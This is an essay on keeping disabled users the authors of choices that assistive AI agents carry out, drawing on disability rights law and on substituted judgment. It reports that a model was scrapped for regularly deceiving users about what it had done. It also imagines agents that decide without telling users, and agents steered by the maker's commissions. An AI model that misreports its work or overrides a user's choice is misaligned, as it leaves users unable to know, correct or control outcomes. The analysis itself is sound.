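# Preserving user authorship when assistive AI agents act for people with disabilities

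## What does it mean for a choice to be yours when an agent carries it out?

An assistive agent is an AI system that acts in software or the physical world for a disabled person, at that person's request. It might fill in a benefits form for someone who is blind, order groceries for someone who cannot use a mouse, or move a robot arm that holds a spoon. A person is the author of an outcome when it follows from what they wanted and chose, even if someone or something else carried it out. People have long had others carry out their choices, and we usually consider a dictated letter to be the work of the person who dictated it. But an agent can make small choices as it works without the user noticing.

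### Deciding and carrying out

A woman with paralysed arms might employ an attendant and tell him at breakfast to fry two eggs, hard, and put them on the blue plate. The choice of breakfast is hers, although he does all the cooking. If he brings porridge instead because he thinks it healthier, she has lost that choice, even if the porridge is good.

The independent living movement distinguished between doing a task oneself and controlling how it is done. It grew up in Berkeley, California, in the 1960s and early 1970s, around disabled students such as Ed Roberts, who was paralysed by polio. Rehabilitation professionals then measured independence by what a patient could do unaided. On the Barthel index, a 1965 scale still in use, a person who eats without help scores higher than one who needs someone to cut up the food. The movement rejected that measure. The British activist Simon Brisenden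 argued in 1986 that independent people are those who control their own lives, whether or not they perform every task themselves. In a familiar illustration, one man takes two hours to dress alone and is then too tired to go out, while another dresses in fifteen minutes with an attendant and goes to work. The movement considered the second man more independent. In practice, control over help meant that disabled people hired and trained their attendants, set their hours and could dismiss them. General Comment No. 5 (2017), from the UN committee on disability rights, similarly ties independent living to choice and control rather than to doing daily tasks alone.

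In *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (2018), Cynthia Bennett, Erin Brady and Stacy Branham questioned their field's emphasis on independence and offered interdependence as a complement. They drew on disability activism and scholarship to argue that everyone relies on other people, devices and their surroundings. Researchers who look only at one user and one device therefore miss much of the help, including the help that disabled people give. For example, a blind man walking with a sighted friend may be the one who knows the way.

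The independent living and interdependence views suggest slightly different pictures of a choice. In the first, the user already knows what she wants and gives an order. In the second, she may find out what she wants by talking to the helper. If the attendant mentions that the eggs are a week old and she decides on toast, the toast is still her choice. Supported decision-making, in which a person decides with help from chosen supporters and remains the legal decision-maker, rests on the same idea. Authorship therefore requires that the user made the decision, but not that she knew what she wanted before the help began.

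### Three conditions of authorship

A user is the author of an outcome that an agent brought about when three things hold:

- Knowledge: the user knew there was a choice.
- Dependence: the outcome depended on what the user wanted, so that a different wish would have led to a different outcome.
- Control: the user could have stopped or changed it.

Each of these can fail even when the task succeeds. Ines, a hypothetical user with muscular dystrophy, works her computer with a single switch. She asks an agent to book her a wheelchair space on a Saturday train to her sister's. In every version of this example, the agent books a valid ticket with the space, and Ines arrives on Saturday.

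Suppose two trains had a space, a direct one at noon and a cheaper one at seven in the morning with a change. The agent booked the seven o'clock and told Ines that her ticket was ready. She never learned about the noon train, so she lacked knowledge of her options.

Now suppose that the agent described both trains and Ines picked the noon one. Unknown to her, the software always books whichever train pays its maker a commission, and this Saturday that was the noon train. She got what she asked for by luck, because the software would have booked noon even if she had picked seven. The booking did not depend on her choice, and asking her whether she was satisfied would not reveal that.

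Or suppose she had told the agent she hates early starts, so it booked the noon train, explained the alternative, and showed a cancel button for ten seconds. She needs twenty seconds to reach that button with her switch. She knew about the choice, and the booking followed her wishes, but she had no control over it. A developer who counted only completed bookings would count all three versions as successes.

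These conditions do not require the agent to consult Ines about everything. They apply only at decision points, the steps where more than one option fits the request and the user might care which one the agent takes. Ines also does not have to know about a choice at the moment the agent acts on it. If she set a rule, such as "always the direct train", and can still change it, a booking made under that rule is hers even if she was asleep at the time.

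A person who gets what she wants only when it matches what her helper was going to do anyway does not have the control that the independent living movement asked for. Harry Frankfurt's argument in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) suggests an objection. Frankfurt imagined a man who does something for his own reasons while someone else waits, ready to force him if he wavers. The man never wavers, and Frankfurt concluded that he is responsible for the act although he could not have done otherwise. By the same reasoning, Ines's noon trip might be fully hers even though the software would have put her on that train regardless. But Frankfurt was asking about blame for a single act, in a story that stipulates what the man wants, whereas authorship concerns an ongoing arrangement with a helper who may have misunderstood the person. Being able to stop the agent also lets her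 correct it when it has guessed wrong.

### How agents and access tools work

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by reading the screen or its code and then clicking and typing. A program captures the screen as a picture, a structured list of its buttons, fields and text, or both. A language model receives this along with the user's request and a record of the steps so far, plans the next step, and outputs an action, such as clicking a button. The program performs the action and captures the changed screen, and the process repeats until the model marks the task as finished. A single form can take dozens of rounds, and any of them may contain a decision point.

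Errors can enter at any point in the agent's loop. Ashok (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, found failures in grounding (matching an instruction to the right thing on the screen), planning, constraint-tracking and termination (knowing when to stop). Failures in constraint-tracking affect authorship most directly. If the agent loses track of "with a wheelchair space" around the ninth step, the outcome no longer depends on what Ines wanted.

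A screen reader speaks the contents of a screen or shows them in braille. Apple's *Accessibility Features* describes VoiceOver, the company's screen reader, which people control with gestures on a touchscreen or trackpad, or with a keyboard. Output comes in sequence, so a blind shopper hears one at a time, or jumps between headings to find, the twenty prices that a sighted shopper could see at a glance. The screen reader may announce an unlabelled button only as "button". In *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, Flanagan (2026) points out that screen readers depend on structural information that developers put into a site's code, and that agents increasingly use some of the same information. Businesses that rebuild their sites to suit agents could make them better or worse for screen reader users, and Flanagan thinks it is too early to tell which. The draft charter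 for a working group on the "agentic web" at W3C, the body that sets web standards, names two accessibility groups to coordinate with.

Switch access means controlling a device with one or a few switches. Usually a highlight moves from item to item, and the user activates the switch with a hand, a cheek or a puff of breath when the highlight reaches the item she wants. If an on-screen keyboard has 36 characters in a six-by-six grid and the highlight moves once a second, the average wait is 18.5 seconds when it goes through the characters one at a time. If it moves down the rows first and then across the chosen row, the average falls to 7 seconds, 3.5 to reach the row and 3.5 to reach the character. Word prediction also helps, but typing remains slow.

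Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the devices and methods that people use when they cannot rely on speech, from printed letter boards to tablets that speak typed text aloud. Users select letters or symbols by touch, with their eyes or with a switch, and most produce far fewer words a minute than a person speaking.

### Why delegation is worth more, and risks more

An agent saves more time for people whose input is slower. Digital Accessibility Centre's *AI, Accessibility, and Trust* describes Siân, who has cerebral palsy and limited control of her hands. Small, intricate tasks can take her a long time. She works her computer mainly by voice and compares ChatGPT to having a personal assistant. Some experimental evidence also suggests that agents help. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) summarizes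 a comparison in which 30 blind and low-vision people used either a conversational browsing system or traditional screen readers. The researchers reported better task success with the conversational system, but it was a research prototype and the result may not carry over to commercial agents.

Slow input also makes it time-consuming to say exactly what one wants. On its help page for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, OpenAI warns against vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." At seven seconds per character, a switch user needs a little over four minutes to enter that 37-character sentence. A careful request of 200 characters, with the exceptions spelled out, would take more than twenty-three minutes. OpenAI also tells users to stop a task immediately if something looks suspicious, which they can do only if they can see what is happening and act quickly. So the people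 with the most to gain from a short, open-ended instruction are often those least able to step in when it goes wrong.

Checking the agent's work also takes time. Suppose the agent gets one grocery order in twenty wrong, and a wrong order takes an hour to sort out. Errors then take an average of three minutes per order to fix. Someone who can look over the basket in twenty seconds saves time by always checking. Someone who needs five minutes to go through it with a screen reader saves time by not checking, but then the errors go through. If slow input means that she needs five hours to sort out a wrong order, checking saves time again, but it still uses some of the time she hoped to save.

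Blind users already run into this with AI tools that only describe things. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes participants in a 2026 study by the American Foundation for the Blind. One pointed a description tool at a medication label and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The label was on a tube of ointment or a similar topical product, and the participant called the mistake obvious. Another had an AI tool read tax forms and avoided serious filing errors only by checking with a human. Both participants caught the errors, but a plausible wrong dose read out to someone living alone would be a silent failure (an error that the agent does not report and the user cannot readily detect) and would be unlikely to appear in survey answers.

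### Consumer agents in late 2026

Agents of this kind became mass-market products in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists sending email, filling out forms and making purchases among its tasks, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI followed with Dots on September 29. According to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, connects to more than 4,000 apps and takes instructions by text message or voice call. Dots at first required a plan costing $100 a month, Forlini reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta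 Muse* (2026). On December 2 OpenAI opened them to $20 subscribers and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

Meta and OpenAI both say that the user stays in charge. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system, Sentinel, that allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Users can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex, so Muse asks only about the more sensitive ones. OpenAI lets users write their own rules for a Dot and runs a separate check before the Dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that runs a security check on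 every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves with, for example, a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). A fingerprint scan may be hard for somebody whose hands spasm. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the purchase over time.

Other features of these products make the three conditions harder to meet. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents Dots as assistants that find ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a Dot notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price and starts a refund request once the user approves, so the user learns of the choice in time to make it. In another, the Dot watches for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences, and the user may never hear about the ones it passed over. *OpenAI Unveils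 Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. This gives Meta the incentive in Ines's commission story, though it is no evidence that Muse acts on it. The article also reports that OpenAI scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. A user who relies on the agent's own report because checking the screen takes too long would have struggled to notice the deception.

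The makers are less specific about accessibility. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) calls Muse an agent "Built for Everyone". Meta's general accessibility page lists product features such as screen reader compatibility and keyboard shortcuts but does not mention Muse. The headings of OpenAI's *Introducing dots* cover permissions, action review and approvals, but none mentions disability. The text-message and voice channels may still help a good deal, since a person can use them through a phone already set up for her needs. Google (2025) published a formal conformance report for the web version of its Gemini assistant, based partly on tests with NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows. Apple (2026) started with assistive technology, announcing natural language navigation in May for features that include VoiceOver and Voice Control.

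Users' reports are mixed at best. On AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision people, Darren12 (2026) wrote in July that he could no longer reliably select ChatGPT's Agent Mode with NVDA. The screen reader announced the menu options as plain text, and pressing Enter often switched on the microphone instead. Others confirmed the problem. Some worked around it on the website by simulating a mouse click, but could not get the menu to appear in the Windows app. The thread is short and predates Dots, so it is not evidence of how Dots work with a screen reader. Someone who cannot operate an agent's menus may still be able to start it by typing a request, but will have trouble stopping it if the stop button is in a similar menu.

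## What must a helper do under supported decision-making?

People who help others make decisions already work under legal rules. For a long time, if a court doubted whether a woman with an intellectual disability could choose her own flat, its main options were to leave her to manage alone or to appoint a guardian to choose for her. Under supported decision-making, her brother can go through the listings with her and talk to the landlord, while the choice stays legally hers. Legislators wrote these rules with human helpers in mind, but an assistive agent raises the same problem because, like the brother, it does much of the work and could easily take over the choice.

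### Legal capacity for everyone

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. Under Article 12, disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else, in every part of life. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognizes. A man who owns a house but cannot sell it without his father's permission has the standing to hold the right to the house, but not to decide on his own to sell it.

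*General comment No. 1 (2014)* sets out how the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities reads the article. General comments do not bind states as the treaty does, but the committee uses them when it reviews states' records. The committee distinguished legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning a person's skill at making decisions, which varies between people and with circumstances. Most of the states it had reviewed took away people's legal capacity when they doubted their mental capacity. Some judged mental capacity by diagnosis, some by whether a decision looked bad, and others by a functional test of whether the person can understand and weigh the relevant information. The committee rejected all three approaches. It objected that states apply the functional test to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the test assumes an assessor can accurately judge the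 inner workings of someone's mind.

People with purely physical disabilities can lose legal capacity too. In 2025 the committee criticized a North Korean law under which people with disabilities "in physical function" act through parents or guardians, according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025). The committee recommended abolishing guardianship there, as it has for many other countries.

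States must instead give people access to support. The committee counted many things as support, including a trusted friend, an advocate, help with communication, a bank's plain-language leaflet, and a plan the person makes in advance. Support must be available at little or no cost, no matter how much help a person needs or how unusual her way of communicating is. She can refuse it, change it or end it at any time. It must follow her will and preferences, even when others think something else would be better for her.

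When nobody can find out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the committee requires the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment about best interests. Suppose a man who has been vegetarian for thirty years has a stroke and can no longer communicate. A nurse thinks chicken broth would help him recover. A best-interests decision might give him the broth, while the best interpretation of his wishes would probably rule it out. The best interpretation would be less clear if he now reached for the chicken on his neighbour's plate. Skowron (2019) noted in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'* that the committee had given little guidance on what the standard contains.

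### Agency that depends on other people

If everyone has legal capacity, the law needs an account of how a person who would fail any test of understanding can still make decisions. Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner offered one in *A New Paradigm for Protecting Autonomy and the Right to Legal Capacity* (2010), written for the Law Commission of Ontario. They propose that a person meets the minimum threshold for agency if at least one other person who knows him well can reasonably see will or intention in what he does, and can make sense of it as part of his life story.

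They used "intention" to mean an expressed aim, such as wanting to move house. Will is more basic and shows in what someone seeks or avoids. They quoted Audrey Cole, whose son Ian has a profound intellectual disability. She described how he stops to listen to birds and draws back from unfamiliar medical procedures. A psychologist who had just met Ian might see no meaning in his drawing back, but his mother could explain that he was refusing.

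Bach and Kerzner proposed three levels of support:

- Independent: the person decides for herself, perhaps with plain language or an interpreter.
- Supported: people who know her well help turn her will or intentions into decisions that a bank or doctor can act on.
- Facilitated: nobody can yet read her will well enough to direct the decision, so an appointed facilitator makes it on the best interpretation available.

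This threshold includes almost everyone, but it relies heavily on the interpreter. If Ian draws back and the doctor stops, the outcome depends on what he wanted, although he may not have known the alternatives. If his mother misreads him, he cannot correct her in words.

### The Irish Act, step by step

Most of Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act came into operation on 26 April 2023, replacing a wardship system based on an 1871 lunacy statute. Unlike the UN committee, Irish legislators kept a functional test of capacity. Under the Law Reform Commission's consolidated *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, updated to May 2023, a person lacks capacity for a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to choose, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. The Act allows her to communicate by any means and specifically mentions assistive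 technology.

Several rules make the test harder to fail. An explanation in clear language or pictures is enough if she can follow it. If she cannot make one decision today, she may still be able to make another, or the same one next week. Nobody may treat her as incapable until they have taken all practicable steps to help her decide, and an unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity.

Declan, a hypothetical man with an acquired brain injury, wants to leave his sheltered flat and share a house with a friend in Cork, which would cost him €150 more a month. His sister Aoife thinks he will be lonely there. Her role determines how she may respond.

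Declan can appoint any eligible adult as his **decision-making assistant**. Section 14 in the Law Reform Commission's text lists the assistant's duties. As his assistant, Aoife must help him obtain his relevant information, such as the lease and his benefit records, and explain it to him. She must find out what he wants and help him communicate it, help him make and express the decision, and try to make sure it is carried out. She must not decide for him. If he signs the lease, the decision is his for all legal purposes. Either of them can end the agreement at any time.

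**Co-decision-maker.** If Declan needs more help, he can appoint a relative or friend he trusts. He and Aoife then make the decisions covered by their agreement jointly, and a lease is void unless both sign. Aoife can refuse to sign only if serious harm to him or someone else is reasonably foreseeable; otherwise she must go along with his wishes. A housemate with a history of assaulting him might justify refusal, but loneliness and a higher rent probably would not. The agreement takes effect only once it is registered by the Director of the Decision Support Service, the public official who oversees these arrangements. Aoife is unpaid and reports to the Director every year, with details of all the financial transactions covered by the agreement.

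A court can appoint a **decision-making representative** if it finds that Declan could not make the decision even with a co-decision-maker, or that he needs a co-decision-maker and no suitable person is available. The representative decides on his behalf, but must find out what he wants as far as possible and act on it as far as practicable. The court must keep the representative's powers as limited as the circumstances allow, and cannot let the representative bar a particular person from contact with Declan.

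A helper in any of the three roles may seek only the records that the decision reasonably requires, and may use them only for that decision. The Act excludes some people from these roles, including anyone convicted of an offence against the person. Owners and staff of a residential centre cannot take on a role for someone who lives there, unless they are close family of that person.

The UN committee would object to both the functional test and the court-appointed representative. So far, people have made limited use of the roles that leave the decision with the person. gov.ie's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report* reports over 7,000 registered arrangements. More than 5,000 were enduring powers of attorney, in which people choose someone to decide for them if they later lose capacity, and over 2,000 were representation orders. These figures may understate the use of assistants,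 since the Act doesn't require those arrangements to be registered. Co-decision-making agreements must be registered, and the paperwork may put people off. It includes a statement from a doctor or other health professional, two character references and an explanation of why an assistant would not be enough.

### A Texas agreement

In 2015, Texas became the first US state to recognize supported decision-making agreements. Kohn (2021), in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, counted ten states and the District of Columbia with such laws by March 2021.

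A supporter's role in Texas resembles that of an assistant in Ireland. Zaffirini's *S.B. No. 66*, a bill to amend the Texas law, restates what a supporter may do, including helping an adult understand the options, responsibilities and consequences of life decisions. The adult and the supporter both sign the agreement voluntarily in front of witnesses, according to Counsel Stack's *Authorizing and Witnessing of Supported Decision-Making Agreement*. The standard form, reproduced in Public.Law's *Form of Supported Decision-making Agreement*, has yes-or-no boxes for areas such as health and money. It also commits the supporter to act in good faith, stay within the authority granted, act "loyally and without self-interest" and avoid conflicts of interest.

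Kohn considers these duties of loyalty the most meaningful right the state laws give the supported person. Texas has no equivalent of the Irish co-decision-maker, but its law does more to make outsiders accept the arrangement. A bank or clinic that receives the agreement must rely on it, and is immune from liability if it does so in good faith. Anyone who has a copy of the agreement and suspects that the supporter is abusing or exploiting the person must report the suspicion.

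### What the pilots found

The evidence that support works is thin. Kohn described it in 2021 as "a handful of pilot studies". In one Massachusetts pilot, nine adults chose supporters and signed agreements, and evaluators interviewed them and the people around them. The participants reported more confidence and liked the arrangement. But they were volunteers, and there was no comparison group. The project also enrolled only people who had someone they trusted, so it cannot show what would happen to people who have no one they trust.

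Studies of advance planning, one of the kinds of support on the UN committee's list, have used stronger designs. In a joint crisis plan, a person with a serious mental illness and their clinicians agree, while the person is well, on what should happen in the next crisis. Claire Henderson and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 160 people in England to make such a plan or receive standard care. Over fifteen months, 13 percent of those with plans and 27 percent of the others experienced compulsory admission or treatment. Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) ran a larger trial with 569 people, and the figures were 18 percent with plans and 20 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some clinical teams in that trial did the planning in routine review meetings that did little to bring out the patients' own preferences.

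The trials therefore do not show whether the plans do not work or the teams did not really make them. The trials also measured compulsion, whereas a study of authorship would have to measure whether people got what they had chosen. A plan could reduce compulsory admissions without achieving that.

### Can a helper be a prosthesis for thinking?

In *Thinking about the Good* (2009), Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers defended a strong version of support, arguing that a supporter's reasoning can do part of a person's thinking without replacing her ideas with the supporter's. They compared this to a prosthetic leg, which does some of the work of a missing leg although the wearer is the one who walks. Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability is cheerful on days at the stables and miserable at the day centre. A supporter might take this to mean that she wants work with animals, suggest it,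 and change the idea according to how she responds. She could not have formulated the plan alone, but it is based on what matters to her. Francis and Silvers added that nobody works out a view of the good life entirely alone.

In *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status* (2012), David Wasserman and Jeff McMahan doubted that this works for people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. If someone supplies only a few likes and dislikes, the helper has to do nearly all the thinking, and the life plan may be largely the helper's creation. The comparison to an artificial leg is also weak regardless of the severity of the disability, because a supporter, unlike a leg, may have preferences of their own, such as a love of horses.

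The prosthesis argument is most convincing when the plan depends on the person being helped and hardly at all on the helper. Two supporters who know the woman well should arrive at roughly the same plan for her, and either of them should arrive at a different plan for someone who hates mud. The same standard applies to software. An assistive agent's training and its maker's commercial deals can bias its suggestions, and may do so in the same way for millions of users.

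### Influence and abuse

In English law and systems derived from it, a court can set aside a contract or gift obtained by undue influence. The person who made it need not prove threats. If she placed trust and confidence in the other party and the transaction calls for explanation, the court can infer undue influence unless the other party shows that she acted freely. A typical case is an elderly man who signs his house over to his carer. The UN committee's definition focuses on the supporter's behaviour and covers signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. In Ireland, using fraud, coercion or undue influence to force someone into a support agreement is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

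An agent that steers its user towards the maker's partners might show none of the signs on the committee's list, unless the steering amounts to deception or manipulation. The contract-law approach would be more likely to identify this steering, because it begins with the user's reliance on the agent and involves examining why she made such an odd purchase.

Kohn supports the idea of supported decision-making but thinks most of the US statutes undermine it. In three states, supporters can enforce a person's decision without involving the person again. Kohn imagines a supporter who dislikes one of the person's friends and keeps raising the subject. After a quarrel, the person agrees that he does not want to see the friend. The supporter blocks the friend's number and never raises the subject again. The person did agree, but the supporter chose when to treat the question as settled. Many of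 the statutes also protect third parties who act on what the supporter tells them, so a bank has little reason to check what the supporter says.

Kohn also notes that supporters can influence a person without bad intent, because their values affect which facts seem relevant and which options seem realistic. She reports that a woman with an intellectual disability feared that, under such a law, doctors would listen to her less and expect her to bring a supporter. Similarly, if a bank came to expect disabled customers to use agents, it might listen less to a customer who prefers to deal with it directly.

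Kohn bases her argument on what the statutes allow and gives no count of how often supporters abuse them. People can also support each other without any statute. She quotes Elyn Saks, a law professor with schizophrenia who makes all her major decisions with family and friends and has never had a formal plan. The Irish safeguards address some of Kohn's concerns, although annual reports and registration make support harder to set up. The example of the friend is harder to address, because paperwork would not show that the supporter had waited for a quarrel.

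### Hard cases and the dignity of risk

Melvyn Freeman and colleagues raised a different objection in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights* (2015), arguing that the committee's position could harm people with severe mental illness. For example, a man in acute psychosis might refuse all food because he believes it is poisoned. If nobody may ever override him, he could lose his health or his life, and then be unable to exercise his other rights.

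Defenders of the committee can point to advance plans, in which the man himself says what should happen and when the plan takes effect. They can also argue that the best interpretation of his will, given everything known about him, is that he wants to live. This reply is reasonable, but it lets someone else decide which of his wishes count. Critics can fairly say that this is the same judgment people used to make with a capacity test.

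For less extreme cases, disability advocates appeal to the dignity of risk. Robert Perske used the phrase in a 1972 essay about people with intellectual disabilities, arguing that overprotection denies them experiences other people ordinarily have. The UN committee also recognizes a right to take risks and make mistakes. This argument is a good answer to Aoife, since plenty of people move in with a friend and regret it. It helps less with the man who refuses food, because he does not know he is taking a risk.

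Most decisions people give to an agent are much more like Declan's. If an agent lets other customers buy a non-refundable ticket after one warning, it should not give a disabled customer three warnings or refuse the purchase.

### From a supporter's duties to software

Most users of assistive agents have no difficulty making decisions. A blind lawyer who has an agent fill in a form needs access to the form, and using the agent is no reason to question her capacity. The Irish and Texas laws do not govern her agent, but the duties they place on helpers are still useful as design requirements because they describe how to help without taking over.

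| A supporter's duty | Requirement on an assistive agent |
|---|---|
| Help the person obtain relevant information | Fetch what bears on the decision, and leave other records alone |
| Explain the information | Present the options in a form the user can take in, including options the agent would not pick |
| Learn the person's will and preferences and help communicate them | Accept instructions through whatever input she uses, and pass on her meaning unchanged |
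| Do not decide for the person | Leave a choice open until she has made it or set a rule that covers it |
| Try to get the decision carried out | Finish the task, or tell her what is blocking it |
| Act loyally and without self-interest | Do not let payments to the maker affect what it recommends |
| Accept that she can end the support at any time | Let her dismiss the agent with the input method she has |

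The duty not to decide needs the most care, because every task involves small choices. Aoife can legally choose which bus to take to the letting agency, since her duty covers only the decisions named in her agreement with Declan. Software also needs a scope that the user sets and can change, like the boxes on the Texas form. A user might let the agent pick any brand of rice but reserve all decisions about her medication.

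The limits on information conflict with how companies sell agents. OpenAI's Dots can connect to thousands of apps, and an agent with access to a whole mailbox can read far more than it needs to book a train. Loyalty conflicts with at least one business model, since Meta reportedly plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. A Texas supporter who took a commission on the person's purchases would violate the form's instruction to avoid conflicts of interest.

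The UN committee also wants support to build people's confidence and skills, so that they can manage with less support later if they wish. An agent could show a user how it compared two phone contracts so that she can do it herself next time. Many users would rather not learn, and a woman who cannot use her hands gains little from a lesson in filling out forms. Users should be able to choose whether the agent teaches them, but a company that charges by subscription has little reason to offer that choice.

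### Could software be a supporter in law?

Neither Irish nor Texas law allows an AI agent to serve as the helper. In Ireland, an assistant must be a person aged 18 or over, which also seems to exclude the company behind an agent. In Texas, a supporter must be an adult, which the Texas Legislature's *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015) defines as an individual aged 18 or over, or a younger one whom the law already treats as an adult.

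Software can still count as support in the UN committee's broad sense, which includes accessibility measures and help with communication. In Ireland, it can be the assistive technology a person uses to communicate a decision. Declan could ask an agent to summarize the lease, and Aoife could use one to help him, but she would still owe him all her duties as his assistant.

The best argument for changing the law is that some people have nobody to appoint. The committee says states must help create support for those who are isolated, and an agent is available at any hour. But a supporter's legal position depends on being someone others can identify, challenge and hold responsible. An Irish court can remove an assistant who oversteps, and Aoife would have to face her brother afterwards. Removing a program does little unless the company that runs it owes duties to the user, so a law that recognized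 software as a supporter would have to place those duties on the company. Gerard Quinn, then the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, wrote a 2022 report on AI. He saw benefits for independent living, but much of his concern was with automated decisions about disabled people, for example in hiring.

The law may bind users to what their agents do. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, an electronic agent can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. An American whose agent picks the wrong phone contract may be legally bound by it although she never chose it. In Ireland, a decision Declan makes with Aoife's help is also legally his, but the same section of Irish law forbids her to make it for him.

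## May an agent decide as it predicts the user would have?

Aoife has known Declan all his life and could probably guess which of two houses he would pick, but as his decision-making assistant, she may not pick one for him. Lawyers use the term "substituted judgment" for deciding on someone's behalf by trying to choose what that person would have chosen. Courts have allowed it mainly in medicine, for patients who cannot decide for themselves. An assistive agent that has read years of a user's messages and receipts can make similar guesses, including about people who can answer for themselves.

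### Substituted judgment in the courts

Courts first used the doctrine for decisions about money. In 1816 an English court approved a gift from the estate of a man who could no longer manage his affairs, reasoning that he would have made it himself. American courts later applied the idea to medicine. In 1969 a Kentucky court let surgeons take a kidney from a man who could not consent and give it to his brother. The judges presumed that the donor would have agreed, because both brothers would benefit.

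Karen Ann Quinlan was 21 when she stopped breathing in April 1975. She never regained awareness, and her father asked for authority to disconnect her respirator. In *In Re Quinlan* (1976), the Supreme Court of New Jersey reasoned that she could have refused the respirator if she had been lucid for a moment, and that she should not lose this right because she could not use it. The court let her guardian and family give their "best judgment" of what she would have chosen. It had little evidence of her own wishes, since it found her friends' testimony about things she had said too weak. It relied partly on its belief that the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice.

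Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had a profound intellectual disability and had lived in state institutions since 1923. He made his wishes known by gestures and grunts. In April 1976 doctors in Massachusetts found he had an incurable leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 percent chance of remission, probably for 2 to 13 months, with painful side effects that nobody could explain to him. Most people in that position accept the treatment, but the court withheld it, and he died that September.

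In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, Liacos (1977) explained for the court that individual choice does not follow "the vote of the majority". The judge must try to make the decision the person would make if competent, while counting the person's incompetence as one of the facts. The court therefore had to imagine a Saikewicz who could understand chemotherapy and also knew that he would not understand it once the nausea began. His two sisters preferred not to be involved, and the judges had almost no evidence of what he liked or wanted.

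In Massachusetts, a judge applying the doctrine of substituted judgment cannot authorize extraordinary treatment merely because it would be good for the patient, according to *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014). The judge must hold a full hearing, with the patient present and entitled to a lawyer.

### The order of standards

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock ranked the standards in *Deciding for Others* (1989). *Case and Commentary* (2009) notes that their order has been highly influential in medical ethics. A decision-maker first follows any instructions the patient left while competent. Without such instructions, the people who know the patient best apply substituted judgment. If they cannot, they decide based on the patient's best interests.

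Suppose a retired violinist with dementia could take a drug that steadies her heart but makes her hands shake. Under a best-interests standard, she would probably get the drug. Under substituted judgment, her daughter might refuse it because her mother always put playing first. Under the UN convention's standard of will and preferences, the daughter would have to start from what her mother wants now. If her mother hasn't played for a year and is frightened by her palpitations, the daughter may accept the drug after all.

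Substituted judgment works best for people who once made such decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the orthodox view is that it makes no sense for someone who has never been competent, because there is no earlier pattern of autonomous choice to work from. On that view, the court applied the wrong standard to Saikewicz. The entry adds that a person who cannot weigh a medical decision may still care deeply about painting or her family, and that a good best-interests decision would take this into account.

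### How well relatives predict

In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler published a systematic review of how accurately surrogates, the people who decide for a patient, predict what the patient would want. They pooled 16 studies covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In each study, researchers described hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, to people who could still answer, and asked whether they would want treatments such as ventilation. The researchers separately asked each person's surrogate to predict the answers. The surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

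The same researchers then tried a crude rule, based on opinion surveys, that took no account of the individual patient. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, reported that the rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 percent. Both figures are higher than 68 percent, probably because the scenarios that suited the rule were easier.

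Surrogates may err partly because they project their own wishes. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants predicted that their partners would decide much as they themselves would. Surrogates may also err because they focus more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences, as 78 percent did in a study cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*.

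Nearly all of this evidence concerns hypothetical decisions about life-saving treatment. A husband who misjudges his wife's views on ventilators may still know her everyday preferences well, such as how she takes her tea.

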